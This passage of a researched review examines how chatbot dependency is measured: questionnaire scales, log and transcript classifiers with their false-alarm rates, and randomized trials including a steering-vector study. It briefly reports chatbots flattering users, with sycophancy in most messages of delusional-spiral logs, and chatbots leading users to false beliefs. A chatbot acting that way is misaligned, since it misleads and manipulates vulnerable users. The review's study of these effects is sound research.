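| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 11, one factor | Opening the chatbot without having meant to | 1,040 adults in Taiwan, 301 in Turkey | Good retest stability in Taiwan, alpha 0.91 in Turkey | Poor fit in Turkey |
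| LLM-D12 | 12, two factors | Feeling uneasy about deciding without it | 526 adults in the UK | Alpha 0.84 and 0.91 | No retest, nothing on failed attempts to stop |
| Conversational AI Dependence Scale | 20, four factors | Feeling bad when a server crash prevents use | 547 and 687 students in China | Alpha 0.86 to 0.94 | No retest or invariance results |
| AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence scale | 5, one factor | Emotional dependency only | 5,855 people | "Strong", with no figure | Statements and retest results not in the abstract |
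| Bergen adaptation | 6, one factor | Trying to cut down and failing | 677 people | Alpha 0.85 | Total includes salience and tolerance |
| Affective dependence scale | 9 in the short form | Being unable to bear losing it | People in human relationships | Original figures are not for chatbots | Some statements do not suit chatbots |
| PUGAIS-8 | 8, one factor | Poor control and discomfort without access | 19,484 pupils in China | Alpha 0.94 | No retest, many pupils at the lowest score |
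| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale | 8, one factor | Feeling anxious when unable to use it | 200 students in Paraguay | Alpha 0.83 | Weak links with mental health |

Vasiliu describes four other scales: an eight-item scale about ChatGPT in academic work, a five-item scale of dependence on AI in general, a short scale adapted from one about the messaging app WeChat, and a five-item scale adapted from questions about smartphones. *Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning and generative AI dependency* uses an 11-item scale with three factors, each with an alpha of about 0.8 among 1,869 Chinese students.

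Vasiliu points out that borrowing statements from addiction scales is circular, because researchers who do so will find something that resembles addiction whether or not chatbot use is a distinct problem. Even scores on a single scale can be hard to compare. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has 11 statements with four possible answers each, for a maximum score of 44. Vasiliu gives the maximum as 55, which would fit five possible answers, and Tiring and İslamoğlu mention both formats.

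### One user on two scales

The table shows how the student described earlier, who cannot send a text message without asking a chatbot whether it sounds right, might answer the six instrumental statements of LLM-D12 and six Bergen-type statements. Her answers are invented, and all the statements are paraphrased.

| LLM-D12, instrumental | Answer (1 to 6) | Bergen type | Answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
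| Less confident about decisions without it | 6 | Thinks about it a lot | 1 |
| Loses track of time while using it | 2 | Feels a need to use it more and more | 1 |
| Finds tasks more rewarding with it | 4 | Uses it to forget problems | 2 |
| Asks it about decisions she could make herself | 6 | Has tried to cut down and failed | 1 |
| Goes to it first for help with decisions | 6 | Feels restless when she cannot use it | 4 |
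| Feels uneasy about deciding without it | 6 | Has harmed her studies by using it | 1 |
| **Total** | **30 out of 36** | **Total** | **10 out of 30** |

Her LLM-D12 score is 80% of the way from the lowest possible total to the highest, which suggests high dependency, but her Bergen score is only 17% of the way, which suggests little or no problem. Four of the six LLM-D12 statements are about decisions, which she has difficulty with. The Bergen statements are about craving, failed attempts to stop and damage, and she has never tried to stop.

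Adding the relationship dependency half of LLM-D12 would hide the problem again. She does not treat the chatbot as a companion, so she might score 11 out of 36 on that half, bringing her total to an unremarkable 41 out of 72. A man who keeps failing to give up roleplay could show the opposite pattern, with a high Bergen score and a low score for instrumental dependency. Researchers should therefore choose a scale that measures the kind of dependency they hope to reduce, and report subscales separately.

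### People who call themselves dependent

Milton and colleagues found a similar mismatch among the 74 young adults in their survey who called themselves dependent. As a group, they scored on the "disagree" side of every dependence measure, including the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale and the affective dependence scale. Their median answer was 2 out of 4 for relying on chatbots too much and 1 out of 4 for having tried and failed to cut down.

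This result doesn't rule out dependency among the participants, because the scales had no validated cut-off. On the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a person who answers "sometimes" to eight of the nine questions reaches the problem-gambling band with less than a third of the maximum score. The right threshold for a chatbot scale could also lie well below its midpoint.

The scales ranked participants partly in line with how dependent they said they were. Participants who called themselves dependent were more likely to say that they always needed chatbots to be available (correlation of 0.50) and that they felt uneasy without them (0.46). Some scores were low because only five of the 74 participants used chatbots for reasons related to companionship, so most had little reason to agree with statements about emotional need. The instrumental half of LLM-D12 might have suited them better, but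 the study did not use it.

Users' descriptions of themselves can also be unreliable. Milton and colleagues may have encouraged survey respondents to use the word "dependent" loosely by giving dependence on glasses as an example. Other users may underestimate their dependency because they have never tried to stop. Reports from friends or family could help with this. In the same survey, people described acquaintances who paused conversations to consult a chatbot or could not reply to someone without asking it first.

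Self-described dependency correlated more strongly with how often people used chatbots (0.53) than with how long their sessions lasted (0.17). People who called themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, and the others several times a week, but the median session length was the same for both groups. Some US states require companion chatbots to show a warning after three hours of use, which people who use them often but briefly may never see.

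These correlations come mostly from people who used chatbots for tasks. Session length may matter more for people who stay up all night roleplaying with a chatbot. Frequency of use also can't replace a dependency score, since a user may consult a chatbot ten times a day only because she has to for her job.

### What a trial needs from a scale

A trial can manage without a cut-off, because it can compare average scores. It does need a scale that responds when people change. Retest stability is the place to start, because it shows how much scores move by chance:

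measurement error = standard deviation × √(1 − retest correlation)

If scores have a standard deviation of 6 points and a retest correlation of 0.80, the measurement error is about 2.7 points. A change in one person's score involves two measurements, so it has to exceed 1.96 × √2 × 2.7, or about 7.4 points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Averages over hundreds of people vary much less by chance, so a trial can detect smaller differences between groups.

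A scale can have low noise and still miss real change, so a trial needs one that is also sensitive to change. To test this, researchers could follow users who are trying to cut back. After a few months, an interviewer who does not know their scores would judge who has improved. Scores should fall clearly in those who have improved and stay about the same in the rest.

Questionnaire statements that don't specify a time period can make it hard to detect a drop in dependency. A woman who quits after three failed attempts can still truthfully agree that she has tried to cut down and failed. Trials need statements that cover a short, recent period, such as the past two weeks.

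Low starting scores also make improvement hard to measure. Wang and colleagues found that many pupils already had the lowest possible score on PUGAIS-8, which left them no room to improve. If a trial recruits ordinary users and finds no difference between two chatbots, the safer chatbot may not have reduced dependency, or most participants may have had no dependency to reduce. Researchers can make these explanations easier to tell apart by recruiting people who already report trouble controlling their use and interviewing some of them before and after the trial.

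## Detecting dependency in conversations and usage records

A company with hundreds of millions of users can search records of what they wrote and when for signs of dependency. It cannot interview them all, and the users who most need help may ignore a questionnaire. In published studies of such records, the rates range from 0.03% to 63%, mostly because the studies counted different things.

### Usage records

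Besides counting messages and minutes, a company can use timestamps to measure how much someone chats late at night and how soon they return after saying goodbye. These measures correspond loosely to components of Griffiths's model. Rising message counts could reflect tolerance, late nights could reflect conflict with sleep, and quick returns could reflect poor control. But all of them can have innocent explanations. For example, a nurse may chat at 3 a.m. because she works night shifts, and someone who has just said goodnight may remember a question about tomorrow's train.

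Heavy use is a poor guide to how people feel about a chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) studied people who talk to ChatGPT aloud through its Advanced Voice Mode. It compared "power users", who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, with a random sample of voice users. In a survey with 4,076 responses, power users were only slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, and most people in both groups did not. A company that flagged users by volume alone would mostly flag people who think of the chatbot as a tool.

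Usage records also cover only one company's products. If a teenager deletes Character.AI and continues the same roleplay on ChatGPT, the first company would mistake the switch for recovery, and the second would treat the teenager as a new customer.

### Language models that label transcripts

To find out what users talk about, researchers give transcripts to a language model with a question about each one. Phang and colleagues wrote 25 such classifiers. In one, the model is asked whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name such as "honey", and must answer yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers run first to detect loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and possible dependence. The other 20 detect specific behaviour and run only if a related broad classifier has detected something.

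Long conversations can distort the results. When Phang and colleagues labelled messages one at a time, they counted a conversation as positive if any message in it was positive. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will wrongly flag about 5% of conversations with five messages, but 63% of those with a hundred. People who chat at length would look more dependent even if they were not. The researchers ran a separate analysis to adjust for this, and for most of their platform data the model classified each conversation as a whole.

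Nguyen and colleagues tested how well language models can find 14 behaviours relevant to emotional overreliance, measured against human annotators' labels. For 12 of the 14, at least one setup reached an F1 score of 0.70 or more. F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. No setup found any instance of the other two behaviours, which were seeing no need to talk to other people and compulsively returning to the chatbot.

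Those two behaviours were also the rarest, with five instances and one, so the test provides little evidence about them. But compulsive return is hard to detect in text because it shows up in the timing of sessions, and human annotators agreed on it least. Only 63 of the people who donated conversations supplied usable timestamps, and half of their histories spanned less than about two and a half hours.

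### Estimates from ChatGPT, Claude and companion apps

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which mainly describes how the company retrained its model. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Its category of emotional reliance covers signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations, and is meant to exclude healthy engagement.

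Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They mainly studied disempowerment, in which a chatbot leads someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not really their own, or to actions that go against their values. They treated attachment and dependency as "amplifying factors", which are not disempowering in themselves but may make disempowerment more likely. Conversations that scored higher on either factor tended to show more potential for disempowerment, though this is only a correlation.

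The rates depend heavily on severity. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these figures per conversation:

| Level | Attachment | Reliance and dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Pleasant routines, but independent self-worth: about 1 in 150 | Habitual checking, but normal functioning: about 1 in 150 |
| Moderate | The chatbot substitutes for relationships: about 1 in 450 to 500 | Difficulty functioning without it, distress when it is unavailable: about 1 in 450 to 500 |
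| Severe | The user's identity is bound up with it: about 1 in 1,200 | The user cannot get through the day without it: about 1 in 2,500 |

Severe dependency appears in 0.04% of conversations. Including moderate cases raises the share to 0.26%, or 3,850 conversations, and including mild ones raises it to about 0.9%. The moderate level resembles dependency as other researchers define it, so 0.26% is probably a better figure to quote than 0.04%. In one group of severe cases, users consulted Claude before almost every action, even asking whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the moderate and severe cases, the user had no working support from other people.

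Nguyen and colleagues reported much higher figures (63.2% of 114 conversations, but 9.8% of users' messages), counting any of 14 behaviours. The most widespread, treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, appeared in 58 conversations, and confiding details of one's private life was also common, but neither amounts to dependency. Seeking comfort from the chatbot itself, which the researchers labelled emotional dependence, appeared in 16 conversations, and claims that only the chatbot could meet the user's needs appeared in five.

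Twelve conversations (10.5%) showed observable harm, most often negative emotions. Some of this harm is hard to blame on the chatbot. One woman became distressed after her chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, which she could not afford. But the count would leave out a user who stops seeing friends and never mentions it.

### Why the figures cannot be compared

The 63.2% figure for companion apps is about 400 times the 0.15% figure for ChatGPT, but one is a share of conversations and the other a share of people, so the ratio doesn't show how much more dependent companion apps make people. Suppose 1,000 people each have 20 conversations in a week, and 10 of the 20,000 conversations (0.05%) show signs of dependency. The share of users affected is 1% if those conversations come from 10 different people, but 0.1% if they all come from one person.

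Signs of attachment are concentrated in a small number of users and conversations. Phang and colleagues found that most of about 6,000 power users triggered a typical classifier in less than 1% of their conversations, while a few triggered it in more than half. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, five of the 114 conversations contained 61% of the messages with relevant behaviour.

The studies also set different thresholds. Asking a chatbot about its life can count towards Nguyen and colleagues' 63.2%, whereas OpenAI was looking for attachment that displaces other things. A looser definition could produce a very large figure for ChatGPT too. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that people ask for life advice in about 15% of ChatGPT conversations. Most of those requests are presumably ordinary reliance.

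Finally, the studies sampled different groups of people. OpenAI and Anthropic sampled users of all kinds, including programmers who never mention their feelings. Nguyen and colleagues studied adults who use companion apps and agreed to donate their chat histories, which ranged from a few minutes to many months.

### False alarms when dependency is rare

The false alarms that a questionnaire cut-off produces when dependency is rare become a much bigger problem when a detector runs on every user. Suppose that 0.15% of users really have the problem and that a detector has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of those who have it) and 99% specificity (it correctly leaves alone 99% of those who do not). Among 100,000 users, the results would be:

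| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the problem | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Does not have it | 999 | 98,851 | 99,850 |
| Total | 1,134 | 98,866 | 100,000 |

Only 135 of the 1,134 flagged users, or about 12%, have the problem. For half of the flagged users to have it, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.86%. OpenAI's post acknowledges this difficulty and compares it to testing for a rare disease, but does not give its detector's accuracy. A detector with 99% specificity would flag at least 1% of users, so OpenAI must either have a much more specific detector or have corrected its estimate for false alarms.

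The same arithmetic casts doubt on Anthropic's rarest categories. Sharma and colleagues used a cheaper model to screen out irrelevant conversations, and their main classifier labeled about 600 of the remaining 110,000 or so as severe dependency. If it wrongly gave that label to 0.5% of these conversations, errors could account for nearly all of the 600. The researchers compared the classifier's ratings with a person's on 50 conversations. The ratings matched exactly in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%, but 50 conversations are too few to rule out an error rate of 0.5%.

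Nguyen and colleagues' detectors have a similar problem, because the researchers tested them on sets in which one message in five was a true case. If a detector had 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, about 82% of its flags in such a set would be correct. But users deferred to the chatbot's emotional judgement, one of the more common behaviours, in only 0.7% of their messages overall. At that rate, about 11% of the same detector's flags would be correct. The researchers warn against treating their scores as measures of accuracy in real use.

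### What a flag can justify

If 88% of flagged users do not have the problem, the company's response should burden them very little. In the example, a suggestion to call a friend would mildly annoy the 999 people without the problem and might help some of the other 135. Locking all 1,134 accounts would cut off many people who use the chatbot without trouble, perhaps including some with nobody else to talk to. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive interventions should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should never justify a drastic one.

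A second, independent check with the same accuracy would narrow the 1,134 flagged users to about 122 true cases and 10 false ones. But a second language model reading the same transcript would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes. Asking users a few questions, such as whether they have tried and failed to cut down, would provide a different kind of evidence.

False alarms also make interventions harder to evaluate. If about 12% of flagged users are dependent, and a message lowers their dependency scores by 5 points but does nothing for anyone else, the average improvement among flagged users will be only 0.6 points. Researchers could easily miss an effect that small in a trial and conclude that the message does not work.

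### What surveys add to logs

Phang and colleagues checked some of their labels against survey answers from about 400 users who held most of their conversations in English, the only language the classifiers covered. Users who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations labeled as seeking support or expressing affection. The labels therefore seem to reflect how people see the chatbot.

That is evidence about attachment, though, since the survey mainly asked whether people saw ChatGPT as a tool or a companion. Its sample was also skewed, because people chose whether to answer and the survey appeared only on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones.

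The researchers' randomized trial came closer to testing for dependency because its participants filled in dependency questionnaires. Participants who were lonelier at the start had more emotional conversations, but the researchers did not see a similar pattern for those who started with higher scores for emotional dependence or problematic use. This is discouraging for detecting dependency from transcripts, though the trial's conditions may have made a pattern harder to see. Many participants had to discuss assigned topics, and most used ChatGPT for little more than the required five minutes a day.

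In the platform's logs, most classifiers fired 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text, probably because people looking for an emotional conversation choose voice. When the researchers assigned voice or text at random in the trial, they found no clear evidence that voice makes people emotional.

### Roleplay mistaken for sincere speech

A user who writes "I cannot live without you" may mean it or may be playing a fictional character. Nguyen and colleagues read all 155 donated transcripts to find the 41 they excluded as pure storytelling. A company with millions of conversations a day would have to use a model to make that distinction.

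Removing pure storytelling still leaves conversations that mix fiction with the user's own life. One of the 12 conversations with observable harm centred on an imaginary breakup with a chatbot that played the user's former partner. Sharma and colleagues found the same ambiguity in Claude conversations where one group of users wrote long stories about suicidal or abused characters. The researchers could not tell what these themes meant to the writers, although two writers briefly mentioned real distress or said they were using the story to work through trauma.

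A detector that ignored stories would miss escapist roleplayers. The timing of their sessions may be more informative than their words, because a character can threaten to die without anything being wrong with the user. A user who repeatedly says goodnight but is still writing the scene at 4 a.m. may be having trouble stopping.

### Privacy

Companies can label conversations without letting employees read them. Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers automatically and kept only the categories, which they linked to internal user identifiers. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, an Anthropic tool that groups similar conversations and summarises each group without quoting anyone at length. To protect privacy, they also analysed each conversation separately, so they cannot say how many people their 3,850 conversations came from.

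Anthropic has since argued for studying these patterns in individual users, which would require linking each person's conversations. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such monitoring could itself become surveillance. A list of users who cannot stop chatting would be as useful for selling them subscriptions as for keeping them safe. Nguyen and colleagues recommend collecting as little data as possible, telling users about the monitoring and giving them control over it. A company could go further by making monitoring optional and showing the results to the user first.

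### Tracking one person over time

Comparing users with their own past avoids some of these problems. A housebound woman who has chatted for two hours a day for a year looks extreme next to the average user, but her use hasn't changed. A student's history can show that she now asks the chatbot about every text message, up from one in ten, even if her total number of messages to it is still below average.

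Phang and colleagues studied power users who had been active on at least 14 days. For each user and classifier, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations flagged. Most lines were flat or falling, and a small group rose. Some of the falls may be an artefact, because people entered the study on an unusually heavy day and were likely to return to normal afterwards. A straight line can also miss relapse, because someone who quits for three weeks and then returns to the old pattern can end up with a slope near zero.

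*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines 19 complete chat logs, many of them thousands of messages long, from people who reported psychological harm. Markers of sycophancy (flattery or excessive agreement) appeared in more than 80% of the chatbot's messages. But without similar logs from people who came to no harm, the study cannot establish which early signs predict harm.

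An upward trend doesn't show what caused it, either. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot's behaviour or an event in the user's life explained the increases they saw. A woman whose husband has just died may talk to a chatbot every night for two months and then gradually stop. A company that notices the increase has a good reason to ask how she is doing, but not to restrict her access.

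## Randomized trials of chatbot use and dependency

A randomized trial can show whether a chatbot makes people dependent, which usage records can't, if it varies the right factor. The main trials so far seem to disagree. In one, the kind of chatbot people used did not affect their dependency. In another, a friendlier chatbot made people more attached. In a third, people were much less likely to keep using a companion app than to keep doing a daily crossword.

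### Voice, text and topic

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). People in the personal and non-personal groups received a new prompt every day. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

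Neither the mode nor the type of conversation significantly affected any of the four outcomes, although the transcripts showed that both the chatbot and the participants behaved differently across conditions.

That is the result in the latest version of the paper, from October 2025. The first version, from March 2025, reported that voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage faded among heavy users. It also reported that personal conversations slightly increased loneliness. People who cite the trial as evidence for or against voice mode are probably relying on the March analysis, which the researchers have since replaced.

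The trial could have missed small effects. With about 327 people in each mode, it could reliably detect differences between two modes of at least about 0.22 standard deviations, or somewhat smaller ones after adjusting for people's starting scores. It also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less over the four weeks, but Guingrich and Graziano (2025) note in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that the same changes might have occurred in the general population over that month.

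### Why the result for heavy users is not causal

Participants who chose to use ChatGPT more were lonelier, socialized less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. The associations were small, with standardized coefficients of at most about 0.06 in the first version.

As in a survey, these associations do not show that longer use caused worse outcomes, because the researchers did not randomize how long people chatted. Adjusting for starting scores does not fix this, since a participant's life can change during the trial. For example, a woman whose partner leaves her in the second week may use ChatGPT heavily and have poor outcomes, even if ChatGPT did her no harm.

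Loneliness may well be both a cause and a result of chatbot use. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected people felt later.

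### Taking the chatbot away

To find out how the amount of chatbot use affects people, researchers have to randomize it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. All of them used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, most mainly for productivity. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

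Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference was 0.16. The two-week group also met more people in person, and some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. So using an assistant less can make people slightly less lonely, even when they use it mostly for work.

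The trial found no clear effect on dependency. Two weeks after the ban, problematic use was 0.12 standard deviations lower in the two-week group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.079). People in that group said they were using AI less than before, but among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, usage did not differ significantly between the groups.

Daily time spent with AI also made no difference to how much loneliness fell. The people who benefited most from stopping were those who had held a ChatGPT account the longest. If long hours had caused the poor outcomes in the MIT and OpenAI trial, one would expect the heaviest daily users to have benefited most.

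The results have some limitations. About 26% of the one-day group missed the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who could earn a bonus of $80 rather than $5.71. Participants also knew which group they were in. To join, they had to agree to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users.

### How a steering vector changes a chatbot

Kirk and colleagues, at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, varied how strongly the chatbot encouraged participants to bond with it. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers that directly changes the model's internal state, because participants can override prompt instructions such as "be warm" by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

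A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it passes on to the next layer. A steering vector has one number for each activation. The researchers multiplied the vector by a chosen amount, λ, and added the result to the activations at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta:

steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

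At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At λ = 1 the researchers add the vector, which makes the model strongly relationship-seeking, and at λ = −1 they subtract it, which makes the model cold and formal.

To find the right vector, they generated about 16,000 examples, each of which paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. If a user mentions a bad day, for instance, one reply might say that it had been worried about her and the other might simply list ways to deal with a difficult manager. The training procedure left the model's weights alone and adjusted only the vector, so as to reduce this quantity for each pair:

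loss = −log σ(0.1 × d × (gain of seeking reply − gain of avoiding reply))

A reply's gain is how much steering raises the logarithm of its probability. Preference training uses the same function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), to convert score gaps into probabilities. The value of d switches at random between 1 and −1. When d is 1, the procedure adds the vector, and the loss falls if the seeking reply becomes relatively more likely. When d is −1, it subtracts the vector, and the loss falls if the avoiding reply becomes relatively more likely. Training therefore produces a single vector that can push the model in either direction.

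Kirk and colleagues trained 32 vectors and chose one that changed the model's behaviour a lot without making it much less coherent. In a calibration study, 297 people found the model steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose. The researchers also simulated users who asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through a conversation. Prompted models moved by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while the steered model moved by less than 0.25. Participants in the trials were therefore unlikely to change their assigned condition by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

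But the vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The trials used a narrower range of λ, but people with a relationship-seeking chatbot probably also had a more flattering one. Flattery may have its own effects. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* that after three weeks with a sycophantic AI, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real social interactions.

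### Attachment grew while the appeal faded

The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, who were to have 20 conversations over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ, to personal topics or debates about British policy, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, another 1,506 people used the chatbot once and returned about a month later.

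The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones in the main trial. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.34 |
| Engagingness | +7.40 |
| Separation distress | +6.04 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Likeability | +5.44 |
| Reliance | +2.71 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
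| Helpfulness | +0.22 (not significant) |

Participants rated the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful than the colder ones. They did rate them 11 points more engaging in the first session, but this lead then shrank by 0.36 points per session, as ratings fell by 0.17 points for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for the colder ones. At that rate, the lead fell to about 4 points over the remaining 19 sessions.

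Separation distress grew in every group over the same month, and it grew faster among people using the relationship-seeking versions. The researchers measured it with one statement about feeling sad that the week's conversations were over. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. The increase is a sign of attachment, but it is weak evidence that anyone would have had trouble stopping.

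Kirk and colleagues also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to their chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, yet 44% did so. These people had reported much more separation distress than the rest (65.6 against 35.9). On average, though, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking versions than to the relationship-avoiding ones, partly because a surprising number said goodbye to the coldest version.

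### The effect of the dose

Of the five versions, the one at λ = 0.5 produced the most attachment, the highest engagement and the strongest wish for future AI companionship. Participants liked the version at λ = 1 less and became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may recoil from a chatbot that displays too much emotion or claims too much human experience.

The peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5, since the researchers tested no other dose between 0 and 1. Kirk and colleagues graded replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the typical 2025 model behaved like theirs at λ = 0.28. If the curve holds for other models, making such a chatbot a little colder should reduce attachment, and making it a little warmer should increase it. But toning down a companion app that is already effusive slightly could make users more attached.

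### Topics, memory and wellbeing

Personal conversations raised reliance by 8.61 points compared with political ones, about three times the effect of the chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour. Part of this difference may come from the questions used to measure reliance. One asked whether participants had used the chatbot's information or acted on its advice that week, and someone who has discussed a quarrel with a sister has more to act on than someone who has debated rail policy.

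Giving the chatbot memory had little effect. In the groups with memory, another model summarized each person's earlier conversations and the researchers added the summaries to the chatbot's prompt. Participants in these groups rated the chatbot's apparent memory at 83.6, compared with 33.0 in the other groups, and saw it as slightly more like a friend, by 2.98 points. But memory did not make the chatbot more likeable, engaging or helpful, and it had no detectable effect on wellbeing. One possible reason is that the relationship-seeking versions seemed more personalized even without memory.

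After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The estimated effect on emotional health was zero (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations), so a large average benefit or harm over that period is unlikely. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a relationship-seeking version, but this boost shrank over the month.

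Participants who discussed personal matters ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics. Compared with people in the single-session trial, the personal group was no worse off and the political group was better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that discussing personal matters failed to help rather than directly caused harm, although they did not randomize people between the two trials.

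### How an odds ratio becomes one person in 23

Averages can hide people who react badly, so the researchers also fitted two straight lines to each participant's answers, one for liking (how engaging and likeable the chatbot was) and one for wanting (separation distress). Liking fell while wanting rose in 23.0% of participants, which the researchers classed as a dependency pattern.

Relationship-seeking versions raised the odds of this pattern by a factor of 1.28. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Starting from a risk of about 21% with the relationship-avoiding versions, which fits the published figures, the calculation is:

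1. Odds with relationship-avoiding versions: 0.21 / 0.79 = 0.266
2. Odds with relationship-seeking versions: 0.266 × 1.28 = 0.340
3. Risk with relationship-seeking versions: 0.340 / 1.340 = 0.254, or 25.4%
4. Difference in risk: 0.254 − 0.210 = 0.044
5. Number needed to harm: 1 / 0.044 = about 23

For every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more will show the pattern. People who had personal conversations with a relationship-seeking version had 1.70 times the odds of showing it as people who had political conversations with a relationship-avoiding version, and the number needed to harm was 11.

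The figure of 23 is imprecise. Kirk and colleagues' one-sided test gave p = 0.025, so an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1, meaning no effect, to about 1.64, which would correspond to one person in 11.

The pattern is also much weaker than dependency in the usual sense. It is defined only by the direction of each line, so someone who liked the chatbot a little less each week and felt a little sadder when it ended would count. More than a fifth of the people with a cold, formal chatbot also showed it, and few of them can have been dependent after a handful of hours. The result is better read as an early sign that warmth makes wanting and liking diverge in some people.

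### Replika and word games

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 Americans to talk to the companion app Replika or play the *New York Times* word games, including Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Participants earned $110 for completing the study, plus up to $10 a week for doing the task every day, and sent in screenshots as proof.

Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the task had on their relationships. After one and two weeks, the Replika group reported more desire for company, support and someone to talk to, but the difference had disappeared by the end. The researchers interpret this temporary difference as a greater wish to connect with other people, but the questions didn't specify people, so some participants may have had the chatbot in mind.

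After the study ended, 14 of 65 people in the Replika group (22%) kept using the app for at least some time, compared with 40 of 65 (62%) who kept playing in the word-game group. Four weeks later, six people said they were still using Replika and 26 said they were still playing the games.

Replika was therefore less habit-forming than Wordle for people who had been paid to try it. But Wordle is a demanding comparison, since it offers a new puzzle every day and some participants may have played it before. The researchers had also asked the Replika group not to share sensitive information with the chatbot, which would have made it hard to confide in. And people can keep using an app without being dependent on it. Few would describe the 26 who kept playing Wordle as dependent, and the six who kept using Replika may not have been either.

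### Why the results differ

| Trial | What it compared | Outcome closest to dependency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Voice or text, and three types of conversation | Questionnaires on emotional dependence and problematic use | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots | Separation distress | 6.04 points higher with relationship-seeking |
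| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika and word games | Continuing after the study | 22% and 62% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks and one day without AI | Questionnaire on problematic use | No significant difference |

These results are compatible because the trials compared different things and measured different outcomes. For example, a person can feel sad when a chatbot goes away, yet have no difficulty managing without it and never open it again. In a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, which Guingrich and Graziano describe, 149 people either had daily social and emotional conversations with a chatbot or carried on as normal. The conversation group became more attached but not more dependent.

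Participants also spent very little time with the chatbots. Ten minutes a day for three weeks is three and a half hours, and participants in the British trial talked for about that long or less in total. One of the teenagers on Reddit reported 89 hours of screen time in a single week. A few minutes a day seems to be enough to make ordinary adults a little fonder of a friendly chatbot, but it is a poor test of whether anyone will lose control of their use.

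Paying participants makes such a test even harder. Someone paid to chat every day has no reason to try to cut down, so she cannot find out whether she is able to. When the payments stop, she loses her main reason for chatting, which may help explain why so few people kept using Replika.

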